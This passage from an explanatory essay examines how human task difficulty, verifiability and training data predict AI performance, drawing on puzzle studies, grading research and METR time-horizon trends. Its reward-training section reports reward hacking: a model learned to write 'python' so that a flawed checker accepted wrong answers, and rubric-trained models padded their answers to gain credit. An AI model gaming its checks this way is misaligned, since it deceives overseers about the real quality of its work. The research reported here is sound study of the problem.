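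The Riemann proof doesn't refute him, because mathematics has completely specified rules, though it is a far larger world than chess. The proof also came from a very different kind of system from STRIPS, a language model that had learnt from human writing containing a good deal of common sense.

Narayanan worries that Moravec's paradox makes people overconfident, leading some to expect superhuman AI scientists soon and others to feel safe from sudden progress in robotics. Computer vision was once a standard example of a task that was hard for machines. Then, around 2012, deep learning rapidly improved object recognition, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared. The results in *RoboWits* could become out of date just as quickly.

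### A hundred puzzles

Several groups have measured both difficulties on small sets of tasks. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three AI models the same 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families:

- Arithmetic: make 24 from four given numbers.
- Maze: find a shortest path.
- Rooks: place rooks on a small board so that none attacks another.
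- Minesweeper: find a square that must be safe, or one that must hide a mine.
- Sudoku: find a legal place for a given digit.

Of the study's 521 participants, 104 did these 100 puzzles, and the rest worked on separate sets that tested changes in presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered every puzzle 100 times under the main conditions.

People got 90.5% of the puzzles right, and the models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time, so the researchers would have learned little from failure rates. Instead, they compared the median time people took to reach a correct answer with the median number of reasoning tokens in a model's valid answers.

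Within a family of puzzles, those that were harder for people were largely harder for the models too. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, about as high as the models' correlations with one another. But when the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations with people were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

Six invented puzzles show how both results can be true:

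| Puzzle | Person's time (seconds) | Model's reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic A | 40 | 100 |
| Arithmetic B | 50 | 200 |
| Arithmetic C | 60 | 300 |
| Maze A | 10 | 700 |
| Maze B | 20 | 800 |
| Maze C | 30 | 900 |

Within each family, the puzzles that take the person longer also take the model more tokens, and the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six puzzles, the correlation is about −0.72, because every arithmetic puzzle takes the person longer than any maze but takes the model fewer tokens.

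Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Accounting for Context* (2026) illustrates it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In that account, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants.

The real data had the same pattern as the invented table. Of all the puzzle families, arithmetic took people the longest but took every model the fewest tokens. Mazes took the models the most tokens, but people solved them in less time than the average puzzle took them.

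Agreement within puzzle families was uneven. Correlations between people and models ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 on the rook puzzles, but the correlation was only 0.15 between people and Gemini on arithmetic, and 0.17 between people and GPT on Sudoku. With 20 puzzles in a family, neither low correlation is clearly different from zero.

The models had to read each puzzle from a picture, without tools, at a low reasoning setting. Describing a route through a maze was hard for them under these conditions, but mazes aren't hard for machines in general, because a few lines of ordinary code can find the shortest path almost instantly. Both measures of difficulty are also imperfect. A person's time includes reading the puzzle and entering the answer, so a family of puzzles with longer answers may look harder than it is. A token count leaves out whatever work the model does to interpret the picture.

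### Studies in which different kinds of task agree

Other researchers found the opposite when they compared different kinds of task. De Varda and colleagues gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of problem. According to Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the correlation between the time people took and the tokens the model used averaged 0.57 within a kind and was 0.97 between kinds. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic was the least demanding kind for both people and the model, and that ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another, were the most demanding. Hu and Wang tested two other models on six of the seven kinds and found a correlation of about 0.89 between kinds.

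Arithmetic was the easiest kind of task for people in one study and the hardest in another, probably because the studies used different tasks. We can therefore infer little from the label "arithmetic" about how hard a task is for people or for machines. In Hu and Wang's study, people added or subtracted two or three small numbers. In the other, they had to make 24 from four numbers, which strains working memory because it requires searching through many combinations.

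A correlation between kinds of task also rests on very few points, seven in De Varda's study and six in Hu and Wang's. If Hu and Wang had replaced simple sums with the 24 puzzle and added picture mazes, their correlation might have been much lower. *HUME* (2025) compared people's scores with those of language models on more points, 19 combinations of a text task and a language, and found a weaker match, with an average correlation of 0.52.

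### Computer tasks that people find easy

*OSWORLD 2.0* contains 108 tasks, such as submitting an expenses claim using a guide, several receipts and a bank statement. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person. The benchmark counts a task as easy for people if it would take less than half an hour and as hard if it would take more than two hours. It counts a task as easy for agents if five models completed more than 70% of it on average, and as hard if they completed less than 30%.

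Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of tasks of medium length and 44.4% of easy ones. So human difficulty helped predict where agents would fail, but it predicted poorly where they would succeed, since only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages fit a group of just nine easy tasks, in which case 11.1% is a single task. Even the best setup also finished only 20.6% of all tasks in the benchmark, so few tasks of any length were likely to count as easy for agents.

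In one booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person does this quickly and easily, but the agent works from screenshots, and by the time it clicks, the advertisement has moved. An estimate of how long the task takes a person doesn't capture this difficulty. Such estimates can also overstate difficulty, since a three-hour task may be long only because it contains many simple steps.

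The moving advertisement may not be a fair test of planning or office skills, in the sense Firestone used for comparisons between species. But the agent has still failed an employer who wants the booking made.

The expenses claim is also a problem for Erdil's rule. Most office workers can presumably submit one about equally well, so the rule suggests late automation, and agents do struggle with it. But evolution can't have had long to shape how people submit expenses claims, so the rule's answer is plausible here for a reason unrelated to the theory behind it.

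### Children and models

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that accept both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, visual patterns, other people's beliefs, mentally rotating shapes, understanding sentences and vocabulary. The researchers judged how hard a question was by whether children answered it correctly rather than how long they took. No child saw every question, so the researchers estimated each question's difficulty with a statistical model that allowed for the ability of the children who tried it.

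Children and models tended to find the same tasks hard, and the match was closer for larger and more accurate models. Within a task, the correlations were mostly positive but small. Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with people and machines agreeing within a kind of task and disagreeing between kinds, so that pattern can't be a general law.

Part of the reason may be that we learn little from which questions a model answers correctly when it gets everything right or is only guessing. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the mathematics questions in the comparison correctly, so their results could not be correlated with the children's difficulties. All the models were close to chance at mentally rotating shapes, so which of those questions they got right was mostly noise.

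But some of the disagreement was real. The children struggled with fractions and multiplication, while the models found mathematics questions hardest when they had to count objects in a picture. The children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the models did slightly better with solid ones. The "mathematics" category included several kinds of task, as "arithmetic" did in the other studies.

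### What stands in for difficulty

A researcher who has no measurements of people often uses a label instead, such as a question's school grade or an expert's rating. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, checked such labels against the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They used a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

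1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

This has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with questions in place of opponents. A question counts as hard if models that do well on other questions get it wrong.

Most of the labels were poor guides to what was hard for the models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder for the models in MATH but easier in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Nobody timed or tested people for this comparison, so it doesn't show that measured human difficulty is also a poor guide.

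Assumptions about people can also create an apparent paradox. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to make volunteers work for their pay. The models averaged 100% at adding three numbers but only 27% at counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits. Belotti and colleagues describe addition as the more demanding task for people, but they didn't measure this. The models also differed widely at counting zeros, and the best one was correct 85% of the time.

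Timing people is a better way to judge how hard a task is than guessing, though they can spend much of that time reading. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, puzzle length had a correlation of 0.67 with the time people took, so the experimenters corrected for length.

Token counts are open to doubt as well. Hu and Wang report that Vankov and colleagues found a model wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting made almost no difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks. Vankov and colleagues concluded that the length of the reasoning may be a learned habit. Hu and Wang found that the setting works mainly as an upper limit and hardly changes how the model divides its effort between problems. They also have evidence against the length being just a habit. People were slower at sums that involved carrying a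 digit when the numbers were written as numerals, but not reliably slower when they were written as words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

Even so, the match between the time people take and the tokens models use can disappear within one narrow kind of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared the two on 50 items made from strings that look like words but aren't. One model, o4-mini, used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but the study found no general match.

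### Using human difficulty in a particular case

The evidence suggests that human difficulty often helps to rank tasks of the same kind by how hard they are for machines. If a model can solve a short logic puzzle, a puzzle of the same form that takes people twice as long is a sensible guess for what it could solve next. For tasks of different kinds, the human ranking may be right or wrong for a machine, and nobody can tell which without testing it.

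It isn't always obvious whether two tasks are of the same kind, but they probably are if the solver gets the same sort of input and has to do the same sort of work and produce the same sort of answer. The simple sums and the 24 puzzle fail this test despite their shared name, and so do fractions and counting objects in a picture.

Suppose an insurance company has used an AI agent on a few simple claims and wants to know which others to give it. It could take 30 old claims of the same type, look up how long its staff spent on each, and run the agent several times on every claim. If the agent fails mostly on the claims that took staff longest, the company can use staff time to help decide which claims to give it next. If the failures are scattered, the company should look for something else they share, such as handwritten forms or an email that arrives halfway through. If the agent gets all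 30 right or all 30 wrong, the test can't show whether failures are related to staff time, and the company needs to try harder or easier claims.

The company might then want the agent to handle complaints too. The agent's results on claims are little help in predicting how it will do, even if complaints take staff less time. The company would do best to start with the complaints staff find easiest, because failures on those would immediately show that staff time is a poor guide to what the agent can do in this work. It can then give the agent the same complaints in another form, such as typed text instead of scanned letters. If most of the failures disappear, the agent was having trouble reading the letters, and a better scanner may be all it needs.

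## How feedback and training data decide what machines learn

How hard people find different kinds of tasks is a poor guide to how well machines will do them, so some researchers look instead at how machines learn. They ask whether anyone can check the answers and whether there are enough examples to learn from. By these criteria, it doesn't matter whether people call the task thinking. People do multiplication, chess and proofs by thinking, but a computer can also check the results of all three, which may be why machines became so good at them.

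In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he called the "verifier's law". He starts by observing that checking a solution is often much less work than finding one. A sudoku may take half an hour to fill in and a few seconds to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

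### How a model learns from marked attempts

A verifier lets developers train a model on problems without showing it how to solve them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the usual method:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a mark of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
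3. The training software compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. It repeats this with other problems.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about 2.65. A rare success therefore has more influence than a common one.

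If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight about 92% of the time. So this kind of training needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and language models get that early ability mostly from pre-training on text.

### When the verifier is wrong or slow

Verifiers make mistakes. Software that compares a model's answer with an answer key may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers equivalent to the correct one. Software tests tend instead to accept wrong code. In 28.5% of the real bug-fixing tasks sampled, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Language models used as judges also tend to accept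 wrong answers, and some have approved an answer that consisted only of a colon.

Random mistakes do less damage than one might expect. The usual measure of a verifier's quality is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.7, so a right answer scores 0.7 more on average than a wrong one. In theory, a model still learns as long as J is above zero, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv in which the marks for 40% of the questions were reversed, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the marks were right. But the theory doesn't cover every case, because another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of the marks were wrong.

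A checker's mistakes are much worse when a model can learn to cause them than when they are random. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on simple arithmetic problems, and it got 85.6% right when the checker was accurate. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model ended up getting only 0.6% right. The model could learn to write "python" to get wrong answers accepted, but it couldn't cause random mistakes by changing what it wrote.

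A verifier can also miss a larger share of wrong answers when the model it checks is stronger. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A verifier that works well on current models may therefore be a poor guide for training more capable ones.

Slow feedback is a different problem. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. If each test took two years, a thousand rounds of testing and adjusting would take two thousand years. Researchers could test many diets at once, but they would still have to wait two years for the results before choosing the next batch.

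### Wei's five conditions

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train for: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. The table applies these properties to four tasks. For a legal argument, the check is a court's decision, and for a research direction, it is whether the results turned out to be worth the work.

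| Condition | Formal proof | Software patch | Legal argument | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly, with hindsight |
| Fast checking | Usually | Usually, once tests exist | No | Rarely |
| Checking at scale | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Low noise | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Partly | No | No |
| Graded reward | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

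Programmers largely agree on whether a patch has fixed a bug, but less on whether the code will be easy to maintain, which tests don't measure. A court may reject a good argument because the facts were against the client. A good research direction can fail through bad luck, and nobody finds out what the alternatives would have produced.

Judging by the scores, training should improve formal proofs fastest and patches second, with legal arguments and research directions well behind. The mathematics results of 2026 fit this prediction. They also suggest that the conditions aren't equally important, since a formal proof either passes or fails.

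The scores also depend on the field. In machine learning, a computer can run many experiments and measure the results within hours, so the choice of a research direction is much easier to check there than in nutrition. People can improve a task's score by preparing the check in advance. Reading unfamiliar code for mistakes is tedious, but once somebody has written a thorough set of tests, software can check any number of patches.

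Wei's law sounds stronger than the evidence he gives for it. He points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks and can't show that AI does worse on them. Narayanan found the same flaw in the evidence for Moravec's paradox.

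The law also applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve". Lean could check a formal proof about P versus NP, but there may be no proof to find, so the fact that the problem is still open doesn't count against the law. Wei does give a rough date elsewhere, predicting that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years".

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

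A model's training examples, like its feedback, affect which mistakes it makes. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places. The procedure is the same for every message, so a common sentence should be no easier to decode than an odd one. But in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

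They trace this to training on predicting the next word. Such a system in effect weighs how well an answer fits the code against how common that answer is in ordinary text:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose the code is "fcnl", which decodes to "spay". If the model's decoding is slightly uncertain, it may rate the letters as a ten times better fit for "spay" than for "stay". But if "stay" is a thousand times more common than "spay", the odds still favour "stay" by a hundred to one. A model that decoded the letters perfectly would rule out "stay" however common it was.

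Common *tasks* have an advantage too. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places in the alphabet appear over 100 times more often on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12, partly because people use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. GPT-4 was much better at the shift of 13, although a shift of 12 is no harder in principle. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers because the number of steps a shift requires varies separately from its frequency in training text.

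Reasoning models do much better on the same test, but the first of them kept the bias. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. The model decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The difference in performance between common and rare tasks did shrink, but it mostly reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder.

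Results from later models are encouraging, but they leave out the most important case, messages that decode to unlikely text. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested o3-mini on all 25 possible shifts. With a short, plain prompt, the model got 93.6% to 98.4% right, depending on how much reasoning it did, so rare shifts were no longer much of an obstacle. But every message decoded to a likely seven-letter string, such as "choosed". In an informal trial, *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) found that three newer systems could each decode a message, but it was in ordinary English and used the common shift of 13.

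Nonsense words are a harder test. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B decoded none of them. Its reasoning often included doubts about its answer because the result wasn't English, and it ran out of space before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included similar doubts about the one nonsense message it was given, but its answer was correct. These are early reasoning models, so their failures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

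The bias may also differ between models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used sentences with nested clauses, some describing plausible events and some not. On hard questions about very complex sentences, Claude with reasoning got 58.8% right for plausible sentences and 60.8% for implausible ones. Reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more when the sentences were plausible.

An employer may not need to wait for the bias to disappear, because a system that can run its own code could avoid the mistake. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher, every program gave the right output, even though the model often got the answer wrong itself.

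### Feedback in place of examples

Obscure programming languages let us see what happens when examples are scarce but feedback is good. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) contains simple problems, such as sorting numbers, in languages with 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. One of them, Brainfuck, has only a handful of single-character commands, so even simple programs are long and almost unreadable.

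In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six AI agents run their programs and see the output before submitting them. Across four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent solved 11.3%. All six had scored within seven points of one another on a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects.

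The two best agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves, then ran the result and corrected the Python. One program that Opus wrote by hand failed the hidden tests, but a version thirteen times as long that it generated from Python passed. Without this method, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

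Feedback made up for missing examples, but only for agents that could connect the new task to something they already knew well. Extra chances to run code helped the strong agents and did little for the weakest. Describing the Python method to weaker agents didn't help much either. When they were given working pieces of Python code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, while Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

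Similarly, the lack of public examples of a company's private programming language matters less if an AI agent can run code and see what happens. Legal or medical work offers fewer chances to try something and look at the result.

### Closed and open domains

A closed domain has a complete set of rules, as chess does. In an open domain, such as law, medicine or most scientific research, no list of rules covers everything that may turn out to matter. Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers often generalise too readily from success in closed domains to open ones. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but a model that writes legal arguments gets no such feedback. In medicine, he adds, a model can't quickly become superhuman if it has only existing medical knowledge.

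He concludes that the things that limit human reasoning may limit AI reasoning too. The modest conclusion allows this kind of argument.

But his two limits work differently. Missing medical knowledge limits everyone until somebody runs the trial, though a machine has some room to do better than doctors because no doctor can read everything already known. A missing verifier slows learning but doesn't limit how good anyone can become. Lawyers learn from slow, noisy feedback such as judgments, criticism by senior colleagues and lost cases, and some become very good. A model can read far more judgments than any lawyer, and it could also learn from the outcomes of thousands of cases if its developers could collect them.

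Some parts of an open domain can still be checked. No one can be sure whether a legal argument will persuade a judge, but software can check whether the cases it cites exist and whether the quotations are accurate. Training a model on these checks should reduce invented citations, though it won't necessarily teach the model which argument to make.

### Grading work that software can't check

When no verifier exists, developers can train a model to act as one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a grader with two parts. One writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for a question, and the other uses it to choose between two answers. Both earn a reward when the choice matches a preference recorded in the training data. Software can check for that match, but the grader learns which answers people or other judges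 preferred, and those may not be the correct ones.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) also lists methods such as letting a model score its own answers against a rubric and comparing pieces of writing in pairs. With a rubric, the reward is usually the share of the available points that an answer earns. If three criteria are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Adding a false sentence doesn't lower the score unless one of the criteria covers it.

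Such rewards can teach something useful. *Autorubric* (2026) reports on a small model trained to follow complicated instructions, with another AI model marking its work against expert criteria. After training, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction in a separate test marked by software. The largest gain was only 4.5 percentage points, but gains on a test marked this way are good evidence that the model hadn't just learned what the AI grader rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which combining rubrics with checkable rewards worked better than using either alone.

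The results in medicine are more worrying. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI grader. They then used three leading models to check the grading. With the weak grader in medicine, all three rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% later on. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

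Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. Using the rubric, the three AI judges preferred the answers from the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubric points rewarded including something, and few penalised errors or padding. They tested this explanation only through correlations. AI judges may also share blind spots, so doctors might have chosen differently.

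Simulation can also replace real feedback if it behaves like the real task. A computer can simulate Go exactly, so AlphaGo's practice games had the same rules as its match against Lee Sedol. A simulated court, however, needs a simulated judge, and a model trained there may learn to persuade that judge instead of a real one. If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check, a model might still write good legal arguments without much legal feedback.

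A developer training a model on legal arguments could combine several of these methods. Software could check the citations, and an AI grader could apply a rubric that deducts points for false or irrelevant claims. Every few weeks, lawyers could compare a sample of new and old arguments without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote them. If the rubric scores keep rising while the lawyers start to prefer the older arguments, the developer should stop training and fix the rubric.

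## How to test whether an ability holds on harder tasks

Knowing how developers trained a model gives some idea of what it should do well, but finding out how far an ability reaches takes a test. Suppose a software firm uses an AI agent to fix small bugs, and the agent does it well. The managers now want to give it bugs that take a programmer a whole day. The small bugs can't tell them whether success will fall slowly as the work gets harder or stop abruptly. They can find out in five steps:

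1. Choose a scale of difficulty that they can apply to a bug before the agent tries it.
2. Collect bugs spread along the scale, including some they expect the agent to fail, and run the agent several times on each.
3. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success at each level of difficulty.
4. Extend the curve a little way past the hardest bugs in the sample.
5. Run the agent on fresh bugs at that level and compare the results with the prediction.

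The word "before" in the first step matters because if the managers ranked bugs by how often the agent failed to fix them, its success rate would fall as difficulty rose by definition. The managers then couldn't use the scale to predict whether the agent would fix a bug it hadn't seen.

### Choosing a scale

The most popular measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes a person, because employers already know what an hour of work is. But that time depends on who does the task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gave outside contractors some problems from its own code. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. A bug that takes a firm's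 own programmer an hour may therefore be as difficult as a day-long task for an agent that has never seen the code.

Asking experts to rate difficulty takes less work than timing people, but their mistakes can distort the result. Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes for which annotators had estimated how long each would take. The annotators had underestimated the easiest fixes by the most. This made early models look weaker than they were, so progress looked faster. The length of task that models could manage seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks over the same period.

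Counting steps works as a measure of difficulty when everyone agrees on what a step is, as in long multiplication, but it is a poor measure when the steps don't depend on one another. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, by Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of length in tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal. A task's work is the number of operations it needs. Its depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs the output of one turn to choose the commands for the next. Creating fifty user accounts with different settings is a lot of work but has almost no depth, since the agent can write all the commands at once. Finding out why a server won't start may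 take only six commands, but it has more depth because each command depends on the previous error message.

Huang and colleagues measure a task's depth as the smallest turn limit at which an agent succeeds. They try limits from 1 to 80, telling the agent the limit each time and stopping it when it reaches that limit. They do this with two models and keep the lower figure, because a model that wastes turns makes a task look deeper than it is.

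Huang and colleagues applied this measure to 734 tasks from six existing collections. In the four collections that software had generated, 94% of the solvable tasks needed three turns or fewer. The collections' makers had mostly measured length by how many turns a model took without a limit, which depends heavily on how the model tends to work. After allowing for the amount of work, depth still helped predict which tasks models would fail, but the ordinary turn count didn't. Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, and none of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of them.

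Depth is awkward to use for prediction, though, because measuring a task's depth this way requires a model that can solve it. The hardest tasks therefore have no score.

Tasks also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues checked METR's longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, but they thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each extra feature cut success by roughly 8% beyond what the task's length predicted.

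The firm would probably do best to measure a bug's difficulty mainly by how long programmers who don't know the code take to fix it, and to note its depth and messiness too. If two bugs take people equally long and the agent fixes only one, those notes may show why.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known use of this procedure. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalyse METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve with base-2 logarithms, which gives

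p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t))).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a horizon of 4 hours and *b* is 0.6. A 16-hour bug is two doublings longer, so the chance of fixing it is

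p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × 2)) = 1 / (1 + 3.32) ≈ 0.23.

The same formula gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. For *p* to be 0.8, b(log₂ H − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The bug's length must therefore be about 2.3 doublings (1.39/0.6) below 4 hours, which makes it about 48 minutes.

| Time the bug takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
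| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, though people often take it to be how long the agent can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

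The 50% chance is also an average over tasks of that length, and an agent does some of them much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This makes repeated attempts less useful. If each attempt at a 16-hour bug had an independent 23% chance of success, ten attempts would fix it 93% of the time. In practice, the agent will probably fail all ten attempts at some bugs and fix others every time.

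An employer who needs near-certainty learns little from either horizon. With the numbers above, the agent would reach 98% only on bugs that take a person less than three minutes, and the curve is unreliable that far from the middle. One of the paper's main authors, in a list of the method's limits written for METR in January 2026, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

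### From an hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks ranged from picking out a shell script by its file name, which takes a person three seconds, to projects that take many hours. The 50% horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate. They calculated that if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

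Growth then sped up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the old trend. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the version released ten weeks before it. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low.

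METR's latest figures come from an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

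A rough calculation gives a similar result. The rise from 59 minutes in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is about 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. But METR changed its tasks during that period. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, for which human completion times are estimates, and some tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse.

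The faster rate shows how quickly a long extrapolation can go wrong. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027, well over a year before the earliest date in the original forecast. The forecasters had fitted their trend carefully, and six years of data supported it. They had written that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had too few models to be sure.

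The meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. The January list points out that most projects that take people months involve working with others, while every task in METR's tests at the time was self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system does as well as an employee whose manager gives regular feedback, or that it needs no manager, and the tests couldn't show which.

### How much to trust the numbers

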